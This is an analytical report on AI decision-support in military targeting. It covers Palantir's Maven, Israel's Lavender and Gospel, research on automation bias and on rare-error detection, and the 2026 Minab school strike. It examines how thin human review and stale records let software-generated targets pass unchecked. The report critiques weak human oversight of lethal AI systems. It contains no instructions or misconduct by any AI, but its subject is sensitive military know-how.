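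Most of the evidence that Maven works concerns its speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided an hour's recommendations equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. These figures come from different settings, and no unit is known to work this way, but they show how easily the software can produce recommendations faster than people can review them.

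CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. The comparison with the Iraq cell covers only the number of targets each team handled, not how many of them were what the file described.

Bloomberg reported the best-known accuracy figures in 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The models have very likely improved a lot since then. But even perfect accuracy on tanks would be little evidence that a model can tell a school from a barracks. A fixed site can also enter the platform from an existing database without any model having recognised it.

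After the use of Palantir's platform in the Iran strikes came under scrutiny, a company spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*). Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to expect more of such software than the contract promises. A planner who sees 150 sources combined on one clean map might reasonably assume that the software has compared them with each other.

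### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public account of automated judgement concerns Israel's war in Gaza, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war that began in October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Unless another source is cited, the description below of how the army used these systems rests on their testimony.

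Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learns the characteristics of known members and then looks for similar people. Someone has to choose the score above which a person counts as a suspected fighter, and a lower cut-off produces a longer list. Abraham reports that the list once held as many as 37,000 people.

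Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings rather than people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises earlier reporting by +972 that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families.

According to the officers, the army gave general approval in the first weeks of the war to use Lavender's lists, and did not require officers to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the software. The officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, for which listening to a voice was enough. The news site Common Dreams quotes B., an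 officer from the same investigation who may be the same person, on verifying a target for "just a few seconds". B. did fuller checks at first but stopped after coming to trust the system.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own work, so it may not hold for every unit or every month of the war.

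The check was also very narrow. The armed wings recruit men, so an officer who heard a woman's voice would know that the software had made a mistake. Hearing a man's voice showed almost nothing, because roughly half of the people the software might wrongly mark are also men. The check could not distinguish a fighter from a policeman, a relative with a similar name, or someone who had been given a fighter's old phone, and the officers said that Lavender mistook all of these people for fighters.

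### The 10 percent error rate

The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. Critics have therefore quoted an error rate of 10 percent, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) treats as one of the investigation's worst findings. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly marked.

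The true rate may have been higher, because the sample came from one moment and the officers said the cut-off score changed. Lowering the cut-off adds people whom the software scored lower, so the added names should contain a higher share of errors than the original ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a list of 20,000 names are wrong, and that a lower cut-off adds another 17,000 names, of which 30 percent are wrong. About 19 percent of the whole list would then be wrong, but a sample taken before the change would still give a rate of 10 percent.

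It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. One source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same definition, they would have marked some civilians as correct results. Nobody outside the army has seen the sample, so the checkers may have been strict and the error rate lower than critics assume.

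The 10 percent refers only to people the software misidentified. Relatives and neighbours of correctly identified fighters come under a separate estimate.

### Estimating who was at home

In earlier operations, the officers said, staff would watch a house to learn who was inside. For the long list of junior suspects, the army replaced much of this with an automated estimate. As Abraham's sources described it, the software started with the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left:

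estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the neighbourhood still present

If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents counted as holding five. A December 2024 New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues described a similar model, in which the army estimated how many people remained in an area from the amount of mobile phone activity there.

Phone data are more current than a census, and in that respect this method improves on the old population tables that US planners have used. It may be quite good as an estimate for a whole district, but it becomes unreliable when someone applies the district's average to one house.

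A model can estimate the number of people left in an area correctly and still be wrong about every house, because frightened families often gather under one roof. If ten houses each held ten people before the war and half of the people leave, a model would correctly estimate that 50 remain, or five per house. But if those 50 are sheltering in two of the houses, with 25 people in each, the other eight are empty. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a home without knowing that several families were hiding in it together.

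The timing of strikes makes this worse. If the army strikes after an alert that a man has come home, it is hitting a house to which people are returning, so the occupancy is probably higher than the neighbourhood average that the model supplies. Phones can also go silent for lack of electricity or signal while their owners stay where they are, and the model would then count those people as gone.

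### The casualty limits

The estimate mattered because officers compared it with a limit on civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported an order from 7 October 2023 that allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, far above the usual limit in earlier fighting.

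In Air & Space Forces Magazine's version, the limit reportedly rose from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. The reports describe a steep increase but differ on which rank of target the limit of 15 applied to. This difference matters because there were many more junior fighters than senior ones.

A casualty limit applies to each strike, so the total harm it permits depends on the number of strikes. A limit of 20 is lower than the US casualty threshold of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it would still allow up to 1,000 civilian deaths if applied to 50 commanders, and tens of thousands if applied to several thousand junior fighters. Software that lengthens the list of targets can therefore raise the total harm a policy permits even if nobody changes the limit.

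### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement that the Guardian printed in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules, and that officers must then weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm, case by case. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

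The Israeli military has been more open about Gospel. In late 2023 it described the system as one that recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim that the machine's recommendation should completely match the person's own identification. That is a reasonable goal for a machine that is learning from people, but it is useless as a measure of human review, because the match would also be complete if the people had stopped disagreeing with the machine.

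The military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers mostly describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if staff stopped following the rules under pressure. The accounts do conflict over whether commanders gave general permission to act on Lavender's list and over what the software is for. The military has not published the system's records, which would probably show how long each officer spent on each name and how often anyone rejected one.

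Later reporting has strengthened parts of the officers' account. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found support for the officers' claims that the army had loosened its limits and used a crude model of occupancy. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had followed the law. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Washington Post investigation the same month found that the army used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after it ran out of targets collected before the war.

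In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 47,000 people as fighters. As of May 2025, it recorded roughly 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. If they are right, most of the dead were not on the army's list of fighters, which is consistent with high casualty limits and poor occupancy estimates. The database doesn't show how many of those deaths began with a Lavender recommendation, nor does it confirm the account of the 20-second review, which still depends on anonymous testimony.

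### What the reviewer sees

Public knowledge of the screens is patchy, and the best of it comes from sales demonstrations. This is how the main systems compare:

| System | What the person sees or hears | What the person is asked to do |
|---|---|---|
| DIEE with DCiDE | Imagery of the target, with measured coordinates and a damage-estimate graphic | Describe the target, choose a weapon and complete the estimate |
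| Maven Smart System | A map with coloured boxes, and a ranked list of ways to strike | Select a target and a weapon, then send the order |
| Palantir's civilian detection tool | Possible civilians near a target | Confirm or reject each detection |
| Lavender | Apparently a name and a recording of a voice | Confirm that the person is a man, on one officer's account |
| Gospel | A recommended building, in a format that is not public | Agree or disagree with the recommendation |

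DIEE keeps the analyst closest to the evidence, because the work still starts with a picture of the target. Maven also makes the picture available, but the analyst can take a shorter route and rely on the markings on the screen. According to Tom's Hardware, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark both friendly forces and no-strike zones. A school missing from the no-strike list would presumably have no blue outline, so it would look the same on the screen as an area that someone had checked and found clear.

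Stanley demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir event in March 2026. Awesome Capital (2026) quotes the explanation of what a user does after finding something to target: "Left click, right click, left click". A demonstration leaves out the meetings and legal advice that surround a real strike, and users can open the underlying sources. But CSIS's description of the interface, which covers fuel, distance and time to strike, mentions no display of the age of a target's record or of who last confirmed the building's use.

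## Why a review of a few seconds misses errors

When a screen shows a target's label but not the evidence behind it or the age of the record, a reviewer can catch a mistake only by looking for something that contradicts the label. Experiments show that people with an automated aid often fail to look, even when the contrary evidence is on the same screen and they have time to read it. In a review of a few seconds, even someone who does look cannot complete most of the checks that could expose a misidentified building.

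### Following an aid that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, if a school is missing from the no-strike list and no alert appears, a reviewer may assume there is no protected site at the target. Automation bias can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong answer from the machine, such as a "barracks" label on a school. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft, attribute both errors to people using the machine's cues instead of searching carefully for information.

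Some of the classic evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

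Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students expected the aid to make mistakes. They guessed that it was right about 81 percent of the time, when it was actually right about 94 percent of the time. They also had enough time to check it. A gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds, and students without an aid almost always noticed. Students with the aid had the same ten seconds, but they had largely stopped watching the gauges.

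The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, which is a real argument for automation. A targeting system might also reduce the total number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be the ones its users are least able to notice.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction each made no significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions. The second crew member had the same screen as the first and also had multiplication problems to do, which is probably similar to asking a busy colleague to take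 a quick look.

Skitka reports that a parallel study found automation bias in two-person pilot crews too, not only in students working for course credit, who have less reason to be careful than officers approving a strike.

A third study helps explain the commission errors. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They knew how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than weighed them and rejected them. If so, evidence that is one click away may have little effect on a target review, but the same reviewer might weigh it sensibly if it appeared beside the label.

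### When people answer before the machine does

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to targeting. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

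They changed it 23 percent of the time. People with slightly more than the least knowledge and experience of AI relied on its advice most, changing their answer an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most.

Some of that reliance may have been sensible. In five practice rounds without a time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot do a task loses little by taking advice. Similarly, a reviewer who cannot tell a school from a barracks in an overhead image has no good basis for disagreeing with the software.

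Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. (The raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

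This is good evidence that some future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do. Training may be the reason, but the experiment cannot show that, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways.

Kahn and colleagues also warn about the opposite error, rejecting a machine that is right. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, by the researchers' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. In the experiment, they found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds suggests that this included people whose first answer was already right.

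The cadets' task was also easier in some ways than reviewing targets. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user may see the coloured box first. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert, and the survey took only about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how an officer would treat the thousandth recommendation from software that is nearly always right.

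### Errors that seldom appear

As a targeting system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which a person might look at an X-ray of a bag and say whether it contains a knife.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become much less accurate when the object they are looking for seldom appears. People missed 7 percent of the objects when they appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in 1 in 100, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time,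 but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Experts have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in daily practice than in that session.

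Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large change in how much evidence people wanted before they would answer "present", but no reliable change in their ability to tell the object from its surroundings. The change in how much evidence they wanted was as large for professionals as for novices.

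In a target review, the rare object is the error, and approving the target is equivalent to answering "absent". If 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, reviewers will approve an average of 49 sound targets for each wrong one they see. After so many approvals, a slightly odd wall may no longer seem a good enough reason to stop. At the 2005 experiment's miss rate for rare objects, reviewers would approve 6 of the 20 wrong targets, compared with 1.4 at its miss rate for common objects. These numbers only illustrate the effect, since target review is a different task. It may well be harder, because baggage screeners know what a knife looks like, while target reviewers don't know what form the next error will take.

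Boredom probably contributes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each and regularly asked them whether their minds were on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-object effect. Habit can matter too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get used to answering "absent" and do it too quickly, and reviewers who press an approval button could form the same habit.

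People also stop searching early. According to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*, radiologists inspect only about half of an image before deciding nothing is there. An estimated 24 to 36 percent of the targets they miss in breast scans are in areas they never searched.

Laboratory results may overstate how many more errors target reviewers miss when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments in which people learned after every answer whether they were right, and military reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer to publish striking results. Rarity probably does make reviewers miss more errors, but the size of the effect in targeting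 is unknown.

### Starting from the label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or number one sees. A reviewer can still reasonably start from the label. If 98 percent of "barracks" labels are right, the reviewer should begin by assuming a 2 percent chance that the label is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every wrong label hides a school, and that the image shows painted games in the yard, which are 20 times as likely at a school as at a barracks:

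odds that the label is wrong = (2 ÷ 98) × 20 ≈ 0.41

Those odds mean a probability of about 29 percent, easily enough to stop a strike and investigate. But a reviewer anchored on "barracks" might think that soldiers paint their yards too, treat the games as only twice as likely at a school as at a barracks, and put the chance of error at about 4 percent. A reviewer who never opens the image would stay at 2 percent.

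The label also affects which questions a reviewer asks. A reviewer who sees "barracks" may check whether the barracks is still active, and could take a busy yard as confirmation, while one who sees only an outline must first ask what the building is. The aircraft experiments avoided this anchoring by having people answer before they saw the machine's label, so they cannot show how many more errors people would accept if the label came first.

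### What time pressure changes

The experiments give less clear support than one might expect for the idea that hurried people search less for contrary evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so either change could be responsible. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between rare-object searches with short, standard and no time limits, although tasks with strict deadlines may also have been simpler.

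*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve people's searches for rare objects. Forcing people to slow down did not help, and neither did having two people search together.

Very short reviews leave even a careful reviewer unable to check an identification. Nobody can trace it to its original source, or phone someone who knows the town, in 20 seconds. This is a stronger objection to short reviews than carelessness, because more time will not necessarily make a reviewer look harder.

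### How independent checks combine

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that each check misses 20 percent of the errors that reach it. One check would let through 4 wrong targets. Three independent checks would let through far fewer:

20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16

That is about one wrong target for every six lists of 1,000. The calculation works only if an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. These invented cases show what happens when that assumption fails:

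| How the checks work | Wrong targets let through, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One effective check | 4 |
| Three independent checks, each missing 20 percent | 0.16 |
| Three checks that lean on earlier approvals, missing 20, 50 and 80 percent | 1.6 |
| Three checks that all read one stale record, which hides 15 of the errors | About 15 |
| Three checks that all read one stale record, which hides every error | 20 |

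In the third row, each reviewer sees that colleagues have already approved the target and checks it a little less carefully. The result is ten times worse than with independent checks, even though all three reviewers still do some checking. In the last two rows, one person with a street map could catch more errors than all three reviewers.

Whether a second look at the same picture helps depends on why the first one failed. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible objects almost at random, so another look has a good chance of finding them. When objects are hard to see, more of the misses happen again on a second look. A new wall around a school is probably in the first group. But if the army has left a compound and the whole site has become a school with the same walls, a dozen people could study one overhead image and all fail to notice the change.

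Extra checks also stop some sound targets. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 980 sound targets, together they will hold up about 140. Commanders will notice those delays every day, but they may never learn about a wrong target that a check should have stopped. This creates steady pressure to shorten or loosen the checks, even if each one is worth the delay.

### How much time there is

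If ten reviewers on duty for 24 hours must review 1,000 targets, they have 14.4 minutes for each target, or 3.6 minutes for each of four checks. This assumes no breaks, meetings or computer faults. Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock would take 30 people working eight-hour shifts.

Two hours per target would require about 83 reviewers on duty at all times, or 250 people in three shifts. The original ten could spend two hours on each of only 120 targets a day. Software that shortens every other step does not change these figures unless it also does some of the checking. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that during the war with Iran, Maven got information to US commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, but faster delivery does not reduce the time a reviewer needs to check a target.

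The table gives rough estimates of what one trained person could do, assuming the files are already open:

| Time | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Read the label, glance at one image, and notice a no-strike warning or a very old date if the screen shows them | Open the sources, compare images or ask anyone a question |
| 4 minutes | Compare the outline with a recent image, look for new walls and gates, and search one map for a school or clinic | Trace the original identification, resolve a conflict between sources or get a considered second opinion |
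| 2 hours | Compare images from several years, find the report behind the label, search local websites, and ask another analyst to identify the building without seeing the label | Watch a school day from start to finish, or count on getting a new satellite image |

A four-minute review is much better than a 20-second one if the error shows on a recent image, but it may be no better if the only evidence is in a document that the reviewer would need an hour to find. A reviewer cannot establish a pattern of life from scratch even in two hours, so somebody must have started that work earlier.

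### When a short final approval could be enough

Defenders of fast approval can fairly reply that the last review is only one part of the process. An analyst may have spent weeks on a target, other agencies may have vetted it, and a lawyer may have read the file. A commander who then takes a minute to approve the strike is relying on that work, as senior people in any large organisation must. The length of the final review is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the target.

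Citing the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues argue that early reports that reviews of targets in Gaza lasted only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a longer review under the same rules might have changed little. But a low standard of confidence and a hurried review can occur together.

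Short approvals could even make the process safer by leaving more time for doubtful cases. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 targets have recent, well-supported files and 50 do not. If the ten reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 950, they have 250 minutes left for each of the other 50.

For this to work, somebody must have thoroughly assessed the particular target, and at least one earlier check must have used evidence from outside the shared record. Someone must also have looked for changes since then. The final approver needs to see who did this work, when and from what evidence, and must be free to refuse. If the screen shows only that every earlier step is "complete", the approver cannot tell the 950 good files from the 50 weak ones.

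These conditions can fail in different ways as a war goes on. Planners may have prepared the first day's targets carefully but years earlier, so the main danger is that a building has changed since. Once forces have used up the prepared list, they need new targets quickly. The evidence for these may be fresh, but fewer people will have had time to question it. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes vetting, an earlier review, optional, so an approver cannot assume it took place.

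### Rushed review and proportionality

The legal objection to rushed review concerns proportionality, which a commander has to judge because no formula converts civilian harm into military advantage. Dorsey argues that decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat this judgement as a calculation, and that the systems' speed and scale make the problem worse.

In a few seconds, a commander can read that a strike will cause an estimated eight casualties and that the limit is ten. Deciding whether eight casualties would be excessive takes more thought, because the commander has to consider what destroying the target would achieve, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether waiting until night would spare the people nearby. A commander who approves the strike without considering these questions has only checked that the estimate is below the limit. Dorsey warns that such decisions can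 seem justified by the algorithm and still break the law.

Dorsey accepts that these systems can improve awareness of the battlefield and sometimes help protect civilians. The use of numbers is also older than AI, as the US casualty threshold shows. The law sets no minimum time for a proportionality judgement. An experienced commander with a good briefing might make a reasonable decision in a minute, and troops under fire may have to make one in seconds. A short review is therefore not unlawful in itself, but if nobody else weighed anything beforehand, it is harder to believe that the commander did.

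If a school is recorded as a barracks, even a careful proportionality judgement may not help, because the file's estimate of civilian harm inside is zero. The duty to verify the target matters more in such a case. A commander whose troops are under fire can say that there was no time for another check, but that defence is weaker when the attacker created the deadline by deciding to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

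## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there. The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, but it was still listed in US records as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces.

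Satellite images, missile fragments and the school's website show what the building was and what struck it. What happened inside the US military is much less certain. The Pentagon has published neither its investigation nor the target's file, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times.

### A school beside a naval base

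In 2013 the building stood inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026, found that work on the walls and separate entrances was apparently complete by 2017.

The other changes were easy to see from above. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis, lists the removal of watchtowers, three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A 2018 image also shows assembly rows and play markings on the ground. These are most of the signs an imagery analyst would use to tell a school from a barracks.

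An investigation by Drop Site News, summarised by Common Dreams, found that the school had operated publicly since 2015 and had a website showing classroom activities. It also found a satellite image from two months before the attack showing children in the yard. That image was recent enough to meet the 90-day guideline in the 2015 edition of the US rulebook, the latest that is public.

The status of the base is more disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on a base from which the IRGC still operated cruise missiles. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told Drop Site that he had seen no sign of this and that "it doesn't matter". Bryant is right in that the children keep their legal protection wherever their school stands. An active base next door could explain why planners wanted to attack the compound, but not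 why they aimed at the school.

### Seven years in which someone could have corrected the record

In 2019, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. People familiar with the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the analyst's remarks never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst, possibly the same one, thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

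The later reviews are more troubling than the lost remark, because a single comment can disappear when two systems don't connect, but several reviewers had a new chance to find the error. The public accounts do not explain whether they missed the changes, or saw them and assumed updating the record was somebody else's job.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff were also using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. The 90-day guideline is about 28 times shorter. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the old imagery did not show the school, but seven-year-old imagery would date from about early 2019, after the wall, the gates and the painted yard had appeared. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it was too coarse to show these details, or someone saw the school and took it for the base described in the record. In the last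 case, newer imagery might not have helped.

Shortly before the war, the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed review, according to a July CNN report summarised by Straight Arrow News. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

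If that account is accurate, the system detected the problem and people chose to go ahead. How bad the choice was depends partly on how many records carried a warning, a number that is not public. If nearly all of them did, the warning gave commanders little reason to worry about Minab in particular. They could still have had the flagged records reviewed. For example, if 600 of 1,000 records had warnings and each took two hours to review, fifty analysts could have finished in three eight-hour days.

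### From the order to the missiles

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets. Planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list.

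Staff loaded the Minab site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. The site was still classified as an IRGC facility, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day of the attack on Iran. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

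The change from hours to minutes applies to preparing target lists, which includes judging how the targets fit the operation's objectives. It does not mean that somebody examined the school for only a few minutes. Nobody has reported how long anyone spent on the Minab file, and some of the work on it was probably years old.

The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, how many did, or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

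Accounts also differ on the number and timing of the strikes. The officials cited by Bloomberg described two Tomahawk missiles. Just Security reported in March that there were three impacts, and that after the first, the principal had time to move pupils into a prayer room and phone their parents before the second hit that room. A preschool teacher who survived told Drop Site that she heard two sounds at once, which fits two missiles arriving together. The timing matters because someone might have had a chance to stop the next missile if it came several minutes later, but not if it came within seconds.

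Outside investigators had trouble settling such details because Iran had cut off the internet. Amnesty International (2026) could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families for its March investigation. It relied on satellite images, videos and three people outside the country who knew the situation in Minab.

### How many people died

Early casualty figures came mainly from Iranian officials and state media. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also cites the UN. The most recent figure appears in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), where the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeats a report by Iran's Press TV.

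| Where the figure comes from | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media in early March, as reported by NPR | 165 | "Many" of the dead were schoolgirls |
| Amnesty International, as reported by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| UN and Iranian officials in March, as reported by Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
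| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Press TV in November, as reported by Sputnik | 168 | 123 |

Sources agree much more closely on the number of children killed, probably about 120, than on the total death toll. Straight Arrow News attributes a toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers to Iranian state media. That looks like a mix-up, since other sources give 168 as the total killed.

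### The civilian harm teams

After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Under the strategy launched in 2022, about 200 people eventually did this work, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Their work before a strike included mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing who might be present and finding less risky ways to attack.

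Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from 10 people to 1. Officials later refilled a handful of posts there to help with the Iran campaign, but the reports do not give a date, so the team may have been slightly larger when the missiles were launched. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

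No member of a civilian harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Even a fully staffed team cannot catch errors if planners do not consult it.

The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It would have had a good chance of doing so, because the school had its own website, a source outside the military's records, and someone mapping civilian life in Minab could hardly have missed it. But ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days. At two hours per target, each person would have needed 200 hours, or five working weeks. They would have had to start in January or concentrate on targets near homes and public streets, which would probably have included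 this one.

Current and former officials told Allam, more broadly, that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible, but some of the people making this claim, including Bryant, had worked on the programme. A reduction across many strikes also would not prove that a review would have saved this school.

### Which checks could have caught the error

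The table follows the order in which the checks normally happen. The accounts of what was done at Minab come mostly from anonymous officials.

| Check | Could it have caught the error? | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target's record | Yes, from 2019 at the latest | At least one analyst noticed the changes, but nobody corrected the database |
| Looking at recent imagery | Yes | Staff reportedly used imagery about seven years old |
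| Searching the no-strike list | Only if someone had listed the school | No public account establishes whether it had an entry |
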